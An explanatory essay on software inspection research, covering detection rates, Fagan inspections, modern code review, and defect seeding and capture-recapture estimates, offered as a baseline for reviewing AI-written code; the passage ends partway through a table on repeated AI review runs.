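# How many defects human reviewers find: software inspection research as a baseline for reviewing AI-written code and plans

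## Defects, reviews and the share that is found

In a software review, people read a program, design or plan to find defects before anyone uses it. Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) described a formal review procedure that IBM had been using on its own designs and code. Since then, researchers have been measuring how many of a program's defects reviewers find.

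Those measurements now matter to people who never write code. Coding agents are AI systems that edit code, run commands and submit changes with little human direction. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes them as producing code faster than people can review it. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) found that researchers widely reported defects in such code, whichever model wrote it. Someone still has to approve the work, such as a programmer reviewing a pull request (a set of code changes submitted for review) or a manager reviewing an agent's plan for moving a customer database. Both would want to know what share of the defects a reviewer can expect to find.

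Even a careful review can miss many defects. *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) describes an experiment in which Knight and Myers planted 45 defects in a C program of more than 4,000 lines and had 14 graduate students inspect it. The students found 30, or two thirds. Whether that is a good result depends on what Knight and Myers counted as a defect and how closely the planted defects resembled those that programmers introduce unintentionally.

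### What counts as a defect

A defect is a flaw in code, a design or a plan that can make the result differ from the specification. Fagan's definition is close to this. It covers any condition that causes a malfunction or keeps the program from giving the results that people expected or specified. Papers also write "bug", "fault" or "error", usually for the same thing, though some draw finer lines. In ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the study text of an international board that certifies software testers, a person makes an error, the error produces a defect, and the defect may cause a failure when the program runs. Some defects cause a failure on every run, some only in particular circumstances, and some never. The IEEE (2010), an engineering association, reserved "fault" for a defect that a running program has actually hit, so that a defect which a reviewer removes beforehand never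 becomes a fault. (The IEEE made the standard inactive in March 2020.)

Defects are differences from the specification, so they may not be visible in the code alone. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a defect planted in a function that calculates part-year insurance premiums. The function divides by a fixed 365 days, but the industry convention is to use the actual number of days. Nothing in the code looks wrong, and a reviewer who has only the code could follow every line and approve it.

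The number of defects also depends on which complaints are considered serious enough to count. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) counted an automatic checker's warnings as defects and found 429,247 in a large collection of human-written Python. Without one class of warning, the total is roughly 227,000. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997), conducted on a live project at Lucent Technologies, was stricter and excluded reports that concerned coding style or required no change.

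A false positive is something a reviewer reports as a defect that isn't one. Any measurement of a review needs to count false positives as well as missed defects, because a reviewer who objected to every line would find every defect. The test set in *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) mixes 65 planted defects with 69 changes that contain none, so that both kinds of error can be counted.

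An escaped defect is one that gets past every check and into use. A defect that a reviewer misses has not yet escaped, because a test may still catch it.

### The detection rate and its unknown denominator

The detection rate is the share of the defects present that a review finds:

detection rate = defects found ÷ defects present × 100 per cent

Fagan calls the detection rate, meaning the share of defects found, "error detection efficiency". Porter and colleagues call it the "defect detection ratio", and papers on AI reviewers mostly call it "recall". Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, use the similar term "fault detection rate" for a different measure, the number of defects found per hour. The two measures can rank reviewers differently. In a program with 20 defects, a reader who finds 4 in one hour has a detection rate of 20 per cent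 and finds 4 defects per hour. A reader who finds 8 in four hours has a detection rate of 40 per cent but finds only 2 defects per hour. Someone choosing a review for safety-critical code would want the second reader, but would choose the first if they went by defects per hour.

Counting what a review found is the easy half. Nobody ever knows exactly how many defects a real program contains, as Porter and colleagues point out, so every published detection rate rests on a substitute for the true total. Researchers obtain one by planting defects, by recording those that come to light during development, or by waiting for the rest to surface in use. (Statistical estimates from the overlap between reviewers' findings are a further possibility, with assumptions of their own.)

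In some experiments, the experimenter plants defects in a program, for example by changing an operator or removing a check, and keeps a list, so the number planted is known exactly from the start. But the choice of defects also determines how hard they are to find, which can push the detection rate up or down. *The Specification as Quality Gate* used one set of textbook errors, such as a loop that stops one step early, and another set that broke conventions of insurance, tax or aviation maintenance. The share that the AI reviewers caught depended heavily on the kind of defect. Swapping an operator takes a minute, while a mistaken idea that runs through a whole design is much harder to imitate, so I expect most lists to contain more of the simple errors. The program will also have defects that are not on the list, and a reviewer who finds one may get no credit for it.

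Recording real defects avoids the artificiality. A team logs each defect it finds while building a program, and an experimenter can later put the logged defects back and ask new readers to look for them. Basili and Selby did this with a program that maintained a database of references and contained twelve defects. In their plotting program, they combined defects that arose when someone translated it with others that they thought representative. A log leaves out defects that nobody found, which tends to make the detection rate too high. It also depends on people's habits, since a programmer may fix a defect without recording it.

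Waiting means following the program through testing and into use, and adding each new defect to the total. Porter and colleagues consider this the most accurate of the approximations they looked at, but the answer arrives well after the project has ended. Even then some defects remain undiscovered, and it can be very difficult to tell whether a defect found late was present at the review or came in with an enhancement a customer requested. Users report few problems in rarely used code, however many defects it has. The total is therefore too small, which again makes the detection rate too high. Fagan's much-quoted 82 per cent, for example, is based on a count that stops after six months of use.

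The number of known defects depends heavily on how long one waits. Paina and colleagues took 20 open-source code bases as they stood on 1 January 2025 and collected the 2,457 defects already present that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. From the pace of the fixes, they estimated that the total would reach between 5,200 and 5,900 after five years, and between 7,200 and 9,400 after ten. The list also includes only defects that maintainers chose to fix. Most of the AI agents' findings that matched nothing on it still turned out to be real defects, so an unmatched finding is poor evidence of a false positive.

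### One review, several scores

Suppose a coding agent has written a billing module with 20 defects, but nobody knows how many there are. Before the review, the organiser plants 10 more. The reviewer submits 20 reports, of which 8 are of planted defects, 8 are of the agent's own defects and 4 are false positives. The organiser removes all the planted defects, and the team fixes the 8 real ones the reviewer found. Testing then finds 4 more of the agent's defects, and customers report another 4 during the first year.

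| Total used as the denominator | Defects in the total | Found by the reviewer | Detection rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Planted defects | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Defects recorded up to release | 12 | 8 | 67% |
| The same, plus those that surfaced in a year of use | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| All the agent's defects (unknown to everyone) | 20 | 8 | 40% |

The reviewer did the same work in every row. If the planted defects had been harder to find and the reviewer had caught only 3 of them, the top row would show 30 per cent, which is below the true figure. The number of false positives also depends on how reports are judged. An organiser who accepted only reports that matched the planted list would count 12 of the 20 as false positives, although only 4 were wrong.

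Testing caught 4 of the 12 real defects that the reviewer missed, and the other 8 were released. Four of those 8 had still not surfaced after a year. A manager who prefers to score all the checks together can use defect removal efficiency, which divides the number of defects removed before release by that number plus the defects users report in a set period afterwards. Here it is 12 out of 16, or 75 per cent, which is respectable for the project but a poor measure of the reviewer.

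### Kinds of review and test

Each detection rate is also specific to a type of review, and the names of the types are easy to confuse. An inspection is a formal review with set roles, individual preparation, a meeting, written records and a follow-up to check that the author has fixed the defects found. In a walkthrough, a group also goes over the material together, but the author usually leads, and the group may spend its time learning the design or discussing alternatives. Fagan thought walkthroughs varied too much from place to place for their results to be repeatable.

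In change-based review, today's lightweight form, colleagues comment on a proposed change in a web tool before it becomes part of the program. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) imitated this in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* by giving practitioners up to ten minutes to review each pull request, which was a single new Python file of about 77 lines. In code reading, a person studies the source code for defects, with or without a meeting afterwards. Basili and Selby's readers used a demanding version in which they worked out what each small part of the program computed, combined these results into a description of the whole, and compared that description with the specification.

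Testing ordinarily means running the program. In functional testing, the tester uses the specification to choose inputs, both typical ones and ones at the limits of what it allows, and to check the output. In structural testing, the tester uses the code to choose inputs that run as much of it as possible; Basili and Selby asked testers to run every statement. In static analysis, a tool examines the code without running it, for example to warn about an unused variable.

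The term "testing" is not used consistently. ISTQB files both reviews and static analysis under "static testing", and Basili and Selby count code reading among their "testing strategies", so a paper's figure for "testing" may include defects found by people reading. Running a test reveals a failure, which somebody must notice and trace to its cause, while a reader finds the defect directly. Readers also report many problems that never affect how the program behaves, and Porter and colleagues observe in their 1995 review that no amount of testing would find those. Comparing the raw number of findings from a review and a test is therefore somewhat biased in favour of the review.

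### Omission and commission

Finding a defect, whether by reading or by testing, also depends on whether the defect is something present or something missing. A defect of commission is something wrong in what the author wrote, such as a plus sign where the calculation needs a minus. A defect of omission is something the author left out, such as the statement that should have given a variable its value. Fagan and the IEEE divide defects more finely into wrong, missing and extra, where "extra" means unnecessary material.

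Basili and Selby note that structural testing is poorly suited to finding omissions, because testers derive their inputs from the existing code and so have no basis for testing what is missing. Tests can run every statement of a billing module without revealing that it has no rule for refunds. Functional tests can reveal the omission if the specification mentions refunds.

Human reviewers face a similar difficulty, because they notice what is on the page more easily than what is missing. An agent's plan for moving a customer database might be to copy the records, switch the application to the new copy and delete the old one. Each step may be correct as written, but the plan lacks a step to check the new copy before the deletion. A reviewer will find that omission only by asking what the plan should contain.

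## Running a Fagan inspection, and where the 82 per cent figure comes from

The 82 per cent Fagan reported comes from a procedure far more elaborate than what most programmers now call a code review. He had moved to software from hardware manufacturing, where a defect in the silicon meant scrapping the parts. In *A History of Software Inspections*, Fagan (2001) recalls that people at IBM ridiculed him for introducing inspections on his own project, and that the early work on the method took three and a half years.

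### The procedure

IBM projects held two main inspections. The first took place when the design was detailed enough that each statement would become three to ten instructions of code. The second took place when the code first compiled without errors, before anyone had tested it.

A normal team had four people. The moderator, who ran the inspection, was a competent programmer, preferably from an unrelated project. The others were the designer, the coder who turned the design into a program, and the tester. If one person had both designed and written the program, that person took the designer's role, and a coder from a similar program took the coder's. Fagan advised against larger teams unless the code connected to several other programs, whose authors might then usefully attend.

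An inspection begins with an overview, in which the designer explains the program's logic, data and connections to other programs. Before this, *Inspections in Application Development* (1978), IBM's manual for other organisations, has the moderator schedule the meetings and make sure everyone has the material. A team that already knows the design usually skips the overview when inspecting the code.

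Each participant then prepares alone, studying the documents to understand what the program should do and how. Participants also review the kinds of defect that recent inspections found most often, along with a checklist of clues for spotting them. Fagan expected preparation to expose a few obvious defects and the meeting to expose most of the rest, but later researchers have disputed this.

At the meeting, one person, the reader, paraphrases the material aloud. The reader has to cover every piece of logic and follow every branch at least once, so the team can't skim the dull parts. Fagan usually gave this job to the coder, who in a design inspection is explaining someone else's work. IBM's manual calls for a reader other than the author, because an author's interpretation can hide a defect.

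The others interrupt with questions, and the team pursues each question only until it recognises a defect. The moderator writes the defect down, classifies it by type and marks it major or minor, and the reader carries on. Nobody redesigns anything or looks for a fix, because Fagan thought a team worked best with one objective at a time. His sample list of defects from a small program includes a name check that ran one too few times, the wrong bytes of a date copied into the year field, and a design that did not allow for a full stop in a surname. Comparing the code with the design would not have exposed that last defect, because the design itself was wrong.

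A session lasts two hours at most. Fagan observed that teams find fewer defects after that but recover once they have done something else for a while, so he allowed two sessions a day. He budgeted 90 to 100 person-hours, including repairs, for a four-person inspection of systems code, which would cover about a thousand lines at his hourly rates.

Within a day of the meeting, the moderator issues a written report. The author then fixes everything in it (the rework), and the moderator checks that every issue is resolved (the follow-up). If the author has changed more than 5 per cent of the material, the whole team meets again and inspects all of it. Below that threshold, the moderator may check the changes alone or call the team back. Fixes can introduce new defects, and Fagan wanted to catch those with little effort too.

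### Error detection efficiency

Fagan judged an inspection by the percentage of the errors present beforehand that it found. He called this detection rate "error detection efficiency". The team can't calculate it when the meeting ends, because the defects they missed haven't yet surfaced in testing or use.

Fagan nevertheless found a use for the measure straight after a meeting, by assuming that efficiency stays fairly constant from one inspection to the next. If a team usually finds 50 per cent of defects and has just found 10 in a module, about 10 should remain. If it usually finds 82 per cent, about 2 should remain. This works only if the latest inspection went as well as the earlier ones. A tired team that found 2 defects where it would normally have found 10 would wrongly conclude that the module had few defects left.

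### The program at Aetna

The 82 per cent figure comes from one program. In 1975, two programmers at the insurer Aetna Life and Casualty wrote an application of 4,439 statements in COBOL, a language for business software. Teams of three to five people inspected the design and then the code. The two inspections together found 38 defects per thousand statements. Unit testing, which runs each module separately, and preparations for the acceptance test found another 8 per thousand. The acceptance test and six months of use found none. Inspection therefore found 38 of the 46 defects per thousand statements, which Fagan gives as 82 per cent.

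These figures are densities, but later readers have mistaken them for counts. Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) collected published detection rates in *Using Simulation to Build Inspection Efficiency Benchmarks for Development Projects* and took the Aetna result to mean 38 defects out of 46. Multiplying the densities by the program's length gives roughly 170 defects out of 200. The percentage is the same and is based on more defects than they thought, but all of them come from one small program written by two people.

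The zeros matter more, because the count stops after six months of use. If another 10 defects per thousand statements had been found in later years, the detection rate would have been 68 per cent.

The 82 per cent figure is also the combined result of two inspections. For a case in systems programming, Fagan reports that design and code inspections together found about two thirds of all defects reported during development, which excludes any that users found later. He adds that each inspection alone found less than 66 per cent. If every defect was already in the design, and the two inspections were equally good and missed defects independently, each would need to find only 42 per cent of the defects present for the pair to reach two thirds, and 58 per cent for the pair to reach 82. The real rates were probably somewhat higher, because some defects arise in coding and face only the second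 inspection. Even so, the Aetna result is not a reason to expect 82 per cent from a single review of finished code.

Fagan himself warned that IBM's operating-system results depended on many factors and did not represent every situation.

### Industrial reports after 1976

In a 1986 paper, later reprinted as *Advances in Software Inspections* (Fagan, 2001), Fagan reported that inspections had found a higher share of defects, 93 per cent, in a 6,271-line program written by seven programmers at IBM in Britain. Briand and colleagues cite two lower results from the same paper. At American Express and the Standard Bank of South Africa, inspections without trained moderators found more than half of the defects. Porter and colleagues, in their 1995 review, repeat the claim that inspection cut the cost of corrective maintenance by 95 per cent on the same Standard Bank project. A large saving evidently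 doesn't require a very high detection rate, and readers can't infer one from the other.

*Experience with inspection in ultralarge-scale development* (Russell, 1991) covered far more code, 2.5 million lines at Bell-Northern Research in Canada. Russell's best-known result is that inspection found about one defect per person-hour, which doesn't show what share of the defects it found. *Lessons from three years of inspection data* (Weller, 1993) described a project at Bull HN, a computer manufacturer, where inspections found about 70 per cent of the defects known by the end of system testing. That total excludes any defects customers found later.

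None of these detection rates came from an experiment with a control group. The last column of the table gives the closest equivalent.

| Where | Reported figure | What it counts | Nearest thing to a control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aetna | 82% | Share of defects found up to six months into use | A forecast of programming time |
| IBM, systems programming | About two thirds | Share of defects reported during development | None |
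| IBM in Britain | 93% | Share of defects found over the product's life | None |
| Bell-Northern Research | About 1 per person-hour | Defects found in inspection | An estimate of repair time after release |
| Bull HN | About 70% | Share of defects found by the end of system testing | The same project before inspections began |
| Hewlett-Packard, a sales and inventory system | 19% | Share of defects that testing could also find | An estimate of testing and maintenance time |

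Developers at Bull HN who were rewriting a program in another language at first decided against inspections, and found that testing took six hours per failure. Once they began inspecting, they found defects in less than one hour each. The comparison is suggestive but loose, because many of the defects found by inspection would never cause a failure. The Hewlett-Packard figure is so low partly because it includes only defects that both methods could find.

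Most of the other industrial figures that Briand and colleagues collected lie between the extremes. ICL, a British computer company, found 57.7 per cent of its defects by inspection. A project with about 700,000 lines of code and more than 400 developers recorded 54 per cent for design inspections and 64 per cent for code inspections. Briand and colleagues expected their data to come from companies that had had some success with inspections, so even these figures may overstate how well inspections usually work.

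### The case for inspection

Defenders of inspection base their case on saving money at least as much as on the detection rate. According to Fagan, repairing a defect late in a project costs 10 to 100 times as much as repairing it early. At Aetna, an estimating program predicted that design, coding and unit testing would take 62 programmer-days, but the work took 46.5, including the inspection meetings.

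IBM made a stronger comparison between part of an operating system, which three designers and 13 programmers produced with inspections, and similar work that had gone through walkthroughs. With inspections, coding productivity was 23 per cent higher, after deducting the time the inspections took, and later testing found 38 per cent fewer defects per thousand lines. IBM called this a controlled experiment, but its "control sample" was a later piece of work that teams also inspected. IBM used it to check that the first group hadn't simply worked harder because someone was studying them.

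The saving depends on both the detection rate and the price of the alternative. Briand and colleagues adapt a formula by Kusumoto, which for a code inspection followed by testing comes to:

share of defect costs saved = detection rate × (1 − cost per defect in inspection ÷ cost per defect in testing)

With a detection rate of 60 per cent, inspection would save 54 per cent or more at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, a NASA research centre, where a defect cost at least ten times as much to fix in testing as in inspection. At the same detection rate, the saving falls to 31 per cent at a banking services firm, where removing a defect took 2.2 hours by inspection and 4.5 by unit testing.

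This formula assumes that every defect found early removes its full share of the testing work. Porter and colleagues object that, in their experience, testers run the same tests whether or not anyone has inspected the code. Published estimates of savings often rest on other doubtful assumptions. Russell estimated that each defect found in inspection saved 33 hours of maintenance, because repairing a released defect took 4.5 working days on average. This estimate assumes that every defect the inspectors found would have reached a customer, although tests would have caught some of them.

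The Hewlett-Packard project claimed a saving of 618 hours. Its inspections took 90 hours and found 12 critical defects, valued at 20 hours of testing each, and 78 noncritical ones, valued at 6 hours of maintenance each. But Porter and colleagues point out that unit and module testing on the same project found defects at about 6 hours each. If the critical defects are valued at 6 hours instead of 20, the saving drops to 450 hours, and it comes overwhelmingly from the noncritical ones. Inspections also cause delays, which Porter and colleagues estimate lengthened one release of an AT&T telephone switch from 60 weeks to 70.

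These objections apply less to another of Fagan's arguments, which doesn't depend on the cost of testing. He says programmers learn within days which kinds of defect they tend to make, how many, and how to find them, and that they usually improve during the same project. His evidence for this is mostly his own experience. A detection rate doesn't measure this improvement, because it covers only defects that were made. Fagan insisted that managers must never use inspection results to appraise programmers, and said that in three years he had found no case of a manager using them against anyone.

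When inspections produce poor results, Fagan blames poor execution. This is hard to refute, because any poor result can be blamed on a badly run inspection. He also had a commercial interest, since by 2001 his company was selling training in the full method. But Porter and colleagues describe a case that gives him some support. Inspections had reduced the defects found in testing without significantly reducing those that customers reported. The researchers, Rifkin and Deimel, suspected that reviewers had learned how to run a meeting but not how to read a program. They gave one development group a day and a half of training in program comprehension, and its customer-reported defects fell by 90 per cent. Two other groups showed no change.

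### From inspection to change-based review

Many organisations have since dropped the moderator, the reader and the meeting. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (Davila and Nunes, 2021) surveys 139 papers on the change-based review that replaced them. A tool notifies the chosen reviewers, who read the change separately and then accept it, reject it or ask for rework. The process has no strict guidelines. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) describes how a reviewer on Google's Chrome browser approves a change by replying "lgtm", for "looks good to me".

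In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers at Microsoft in 2012 and reported that the main motivation for this kind of review was still finding defects. But when they sorted 570 review comments by subject, only a small proportion concerned defects, and those were mostly minor logic errors. The sample may understate the proportion because it included only discussions with at least two comments, so it could miss obvious defects that the author fixed without replying.

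Other researchers have put the share of functional findings at about a quarter. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified 759 findings from nine industrial and 23 student reviews. Three quarters concerned how easily people could understand or change the code and had no effect on what the software visibly did. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* (2014) reports the same 75:25 split among more than 1,400 changes to reviewed code in two open-source projects. Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating Code Review Practices in Defective Files*, examined 11,736 reviews from Qt, an open-source toolkit for building applications. Reviewers concentrated on maintainability even in files that later proved defective.

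Formal inspections produced much the same mixture of findings as lightweight review, so the mixture does not show that lightweight review is worse at finding defects. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite Siy and Votta's analysis of 130 code inspection sessions, in which 60 per cent of the findings concerned maintainability, 22 per cent were false positives and only 18 per cent were defects that would make the system fail.

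Fagan's figures probably include some of this material too. His categories included code comments, the explanatory notes at the head of a program, and maintainability. These three categories make up 26 per cent of the 348 findings in a sample analysis in IBM's manual. Running a program can't reveal a misleading comment, so counting such findings raises the inspections' share of the total. Fagan notes that 51 per cent of what the Aetna inspections found were logic errors, most of them omissions. If we count only those errors and assume that everything found in testing was functional, the inspections found about 19 defects per thousand statements and testing found 8, which makes the inspections' share 71 per cent. This recount is harsh because other categories, such as misuse of data, can also make a program give wrong results.

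Most studies of change-based review can't be recounted this way, because the total number of defects in the reviewed code is unknown. The share of comments that concern defects is not a detection rate. If 25 of a reviewer's 100 comments are about functional defects, the reviewer may have found 25 of the 30 present or 25 of 300.

Krutauz and colleagues tested whether review records, such as the number of reviewers, the length of the discussion and whether the review was rushed, could explain the defects reported after release in Qt and Chrome. Models that ignored the reviews fitted the data as well or better, while earlier defects, module size and authorship had the strongest relationship to later defects. A team therefore can't work out its detection rate from the activity in its review tool, and it can't assume that Aetna's rate applies either. The reviewers may still have caught defects,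 since a long discussion may be about a variable's name and a short one about a serious defect.

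## Planting defects to measure a review and estimate what remains

A team can measure its detection rate, which its review tool doesn't show, by planting defects, a practice also called seeding. The share of planted defects that reviewers find also gives an estimate of how many real defects they missed. Both results depend on the planted defects being about as hard to find as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange.

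### Where planted defects come from

The project's own history is usually the best source of defects to plant. Version control keeps the code from before and after each fix, so an organiser can undo an old fix to restore a real defect. But a reviewer who remembers the original incident has an unfair advantage.

A mutation tool automatically makes small changes to a program, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and can produce hundreds in minutes. Some don't change the program's results, so they aren't defects. Most of the rest resemble typos.

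Writing defects by hand gives the organiser more control. Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022), in *First Come First Served*, planted two defects in a Java change of five files. One was a discount rule that left out customers at membership level 2, although the comment above it promised them 10 per cent. They chose it because developers usually check for boundary cases like this and often get them wrong. The other was a missing "break" statement, a well-known Java mistake, which made the program add a second shipping charge to UK orders.

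A language model can write larger defects, for example by reworking a function around a false assumption, but a person has to check that each result is wrong. A test that passes on the original code and fails on the altered version is usually enough to confirm this. If a project runs its compiler and tests before review, the organiser should leave out any planted defect they would catch, because real defects that reach a reviewer have already escaped those checks.

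The mix of planted defects matters as well as their source. McConnell (1997), in *Gauging Software Readiness With Defect Tracking*, recommends covering all of the program's functions and every level of severity, from crashes to cosmetic flaws. The project's defect records are a better guide to how many of each type to plant, provided they include defects that earlier reviews missed. If a third of the known defects were omissions, about a third of the planted ones should be too.

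The position of a defect can also change the result. When Fregnan and colleagues moved the file with the faulty discount rule from first place to last, the odds that a reviewer would find the defect fell by 64 per cent. At those odds, if 60 per cent of reviewers would find a defect in the first file, only about 35 per cent would find it in the last. Moving the missing "break" made no detectable difference. An organiser should therefore spread the defects through the change and avoid putting all the subtle ones at the end.

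### Hiding the defects and removing them

Reviewers shouldn't know which defects the organiser planted, or how many. Fregnan and colleagues didn't tell their 106 participants that any defects had been planted. In a workplace, it seems fairer to announce that some reviews during the year will contain planted defects, without saying which reviews. However, people may then read more carefully than usual and raise the measured detection rate.

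Small clues, such as odd formatting or a separate entry in the change history, can also reveal which defects were planted. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect*, had a similar problem when checking an automatic scorer with a mixture of true and false claims about code. The labels and the alternating order revealed which claims were false, so Kwon discarded the set and built another with neutral labels and the claims in random order.

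McConnell warns that teams often forget to remove planted defects, or introduce new defects while removing them. His solution is to plant only defects made by adding one or two lines, which can be deleted later. This rule excludes most omissions, because planting an omission means removing something, as Fregnan and colleagues did with the "break".

With version control, it is safer to plant the defects in a copy that is blocked from being merged. After the review, the organiser throws the copy away and the team repeats its fixes for the real defects in the original. Running the tests written for the planted defects on the original will confirm that none was carried over. Comparing the two versions also produces an answer key. Kwon scored AI reviewers in this way, but one of the eight files had no clean version, so its answer was unconfirmed.

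### The seeding estimate

The estimation method comes from wildlife counting. To estimate how many fish are in a lake, a biologist can release some marked fish, take a catch and see what share of the marked fish are in it. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* (1977), a Polytechnic Institute of New York report for the US Air Force, credits H. D. Mills with suggesting the same method for programs.

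Suppose a program contains N real defects and the organiser plants S more. The reviewers find n of the real defects and s of the planted ones. If they find both kinds at the same rate, n ÷ N should be roughly equal to s ÷ S. Rearranging this gives:

estimated real defects = n × S ÷ s

If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted defects, their detection rate is 60 per cent. If they also find 9 real defects, the program probably had 15 real defects (9 × 20 ÷ 12), of which 6 remain.

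The estimate of 6 remaining defects is much less certain than it looks. With only 20 planted defects, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 39 to 78 per cent. At 78 per cent, the 9 real defects found would imply a total of about 12, leaving 3. At 39 per cent, they would imply a total of about 23, leaving 14. Even this range is too narrow, because chance also affects how many real defects the review finds. A review that finds 60 per cent on average won't find exactly 9 out of every 15. Allowing for both sources of chance widens the range to between almost none and about 20.

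If an organiser planted 100 defects and reviewers found 60, the interval for the detection rate would narrow to between 50 and 69 per cent. But 100 defects would be too many for a small change, and reviewers would soon realise something was wrong. The organiser can instead spread them over many ordinary reviews, which measures the team's usual detection rate but gives less information about any one review.

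A small test can still expose a bad review. If reviewers find only 4 of 20 planted defects, the interval for their detection rate runs from about 8 to 42 per cent, so they are very unlikely to be finding most defects of that kind. This is a good reason to review the code again. A simpler approach is to set limits on the number of defects an inspection should report, but *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models* notes that inspectors may then be tempted to report a number within those limits, whatever the state of the document.

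### When planted defects are too easy

The formula underestimates the number of real defects if the planted ones are easier to find. If a program has 20 real defects, half of them easy to find and half hard, a reviewer who finds 80 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones will find 9. If the organiser planted only easy defects, the measured rate would be 80 per cent and the estimate would be about 11 real defects, leaving 2 to find when 11 actually remain. Planting equal numbers of easy and hard defects would give a rate of 45 per cent and the correct total of 20.

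Mutations are particularly risky for measuring a review. Testers use them to judge whether a set of tests is thorough, but readers and tests find defects in different ways. A tired reader may miss a plus changed to a minus, even if the change makes every test fail. If the programmer and the tester both misread the specification, the code may pass every test, but the mistake may be obvious to someone who knows the business. So even if tests caught mutations and real defects at the same rate, reviewers might not.

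A team can later check whether its planted defects were as hard to find as real ones, by comparing the share of planted defects that the review found with the share it found of the real defects known by then. In the billing module described earlier, the review found 80 per cent of the 10 planted defects and 50 per cent of the 16 real defects known after a year. The 50 per cent is, if anything, too high, because some real defects may still be unknown. A gap in this direction is therefore good evidence that the planted defects were too easy, though with so few defects it could still be luck.

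### Comparing two reviewers' lists

Capture-recapture avoids planting anything. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors* attributes this version to M. Hyman. Two people review the same code separately, and the first person's findings take the place of the marked fish. If the second person finds 40 per cent of what the first found, we can guess that the second person found about 40 per cent of everything:

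estimated total = first reviewer's defects × second reviewer's defects ÷ defects in common

Suppose one reviewer finds 10 defects, the other finds 8, and 4 are on both lists. The estimated total is 10 × 8 ÷ 4, or 20. Together they have found 14 different defects, so about 6 remain.

The estimate changes considerably if the overlap differs by a single defect. With 3 in common it would be 27, and with 5 it would be 16. For small samples, the 1977 report recommends adding one to each of the three counts before calculating, then subtracting one from the result. This correction lowers the estimate from 20 to about 19 but does not narrow the wide range. In one of the report's examples, two people find 25 defects each, with 4 in common. The simple formula gives 156 defects, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 88 to 328.

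Repeating the trial narrows the interval around the estimate. The report also considers two people who find 25 defects each, with 7 in common, which gives an estimate of 89 defects in total and an interval from 62 to 148. If 7 is instead the average overlap from three separate trials, the interval shrinks to between 70 and 120. Each additional person is also likely to find some defects that the others missed.

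Some defects are harder to find than others, which biases this method even without a poor choice of defects. Two reviewers with the abilities described above would each find about 9 of the 20 defects. On average, they would have 6.5 in common, nearly all of them easy, so the estimated total would be 9 × 9 ÷ 6.5, or about 12. Together they would have found between 11 and 12 different defects, so they would conclude that they were almost finished when more than 8 defects remained in the program.

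Shared blind spots have the same effect. If neither reviewer of the insurance function knows the industry's convention, neither will question the fixed 365 days, and that defect can't influence the estimate. Two reviewers who hand in identical lists of 8 defects will get an estimate of 8, whether they found everything or have the same gaps in their knowledge. If reviewers talk during the review, their lists also overlap more, which lowers the estimate.

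The error can go the other way when reviewers look for different things. Suppose 10 defects are in calculations and 10 are in the connections between modules. One reviewer finds 80 per cent of the first kind and 10 per cent of the second, and the other does the reverse. Each still finds 9, but on average they have only 1.6 in common, and the estimate rises to about 51. Giving reviewers different specialities makes this calculation useless, though it may well be a good way to find defects.

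The 1977 report suggests sorting defects by difficulty and making a separate estimate for each group. In its example, a program has 1,200 easy defects, 600 medium and 200 hard. The two lists give reasonable estimates of 1,280 easy and 500 medium defects, but no estimate for the hard ones, because the second person didn't find any. Planting works better here if the organiser knows the proportions of easy, medium and hard defects. With 100 planted defects in the same mix, the estimate in the example is 2,231, and the true total is 2,000.

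McConnell recommends using planting and capture-recapture together. In his invented example, they give estimated totals of 967 and 933 defects, and he is more confident because they agree. But hard defects that nobody plants and nobody finds can make both totals too low. He also suggests that a test team could make its two lists by splitting its reports by day of the week, as long as the two groups work independently. They would hardly be independent if the same people were in both groups.

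### Planting defects in AI-written code

Defects copied from human work may be the wrong ones to plant in AI-written code. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java from people and three language models. The models' code was simpler and more repetitive, with more unused elements, leftover debugging code and mistakes in assigning variables. High-risk security weaknesses, such as secrets written directly into the code, were also more common in the models' code. The human code had more flawed algorithms and worse exception handling.

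These differences are a reason not to assume that the old mix of defects still applies. But an organiser can't use them to decide what to plant for a current coding agent, because they come from static analysis warnings, which aren't confirmed failures, and the models are now well out of date.

A log of the same agent's earlier defects on the same project is a better source, although the team should start a new log when it changes model. A new team without a log could give the agent tasks that already have thorough tests, withhold the tests, and keep the attempts that look finished but fail. These attempts contain mistakes the agent made on its own, and the organiser can work out from each failure what is wrong. Asking the agent to write a defect may produce a textbook example that it would never make unprompted. A defect written by a person may stand out if its style differs from the repetitive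 code around it.

Neither the log nor the failed attempts will include defects that every person and test missed. Reviewers have much less experience with a new agent's mistakes than with their colleagues', so a high detection rate on the agent's known defects is weaker evidence about its unknown ones than it would be for human code.

### Repeated runs on the same defects

Counting the same planted defects several times can mislead an organiser, even when the defects are well chosen. Kwon ran several AI review procedures three times on each of eight files with planted defects, which gave 24 results per procedure. A procedure that made two passes over the code found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs, while one that made a single pass found it in 14. A standard test gave a p-value of 0.017, meaning that if the procedures were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance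 less than 2 per cent of the time. This is below the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

But the test treated the 24 results as independent, even though they came from only eight files. The number of successful runs per file shows the problem.

| File | One pass | Two passes | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | +3 |
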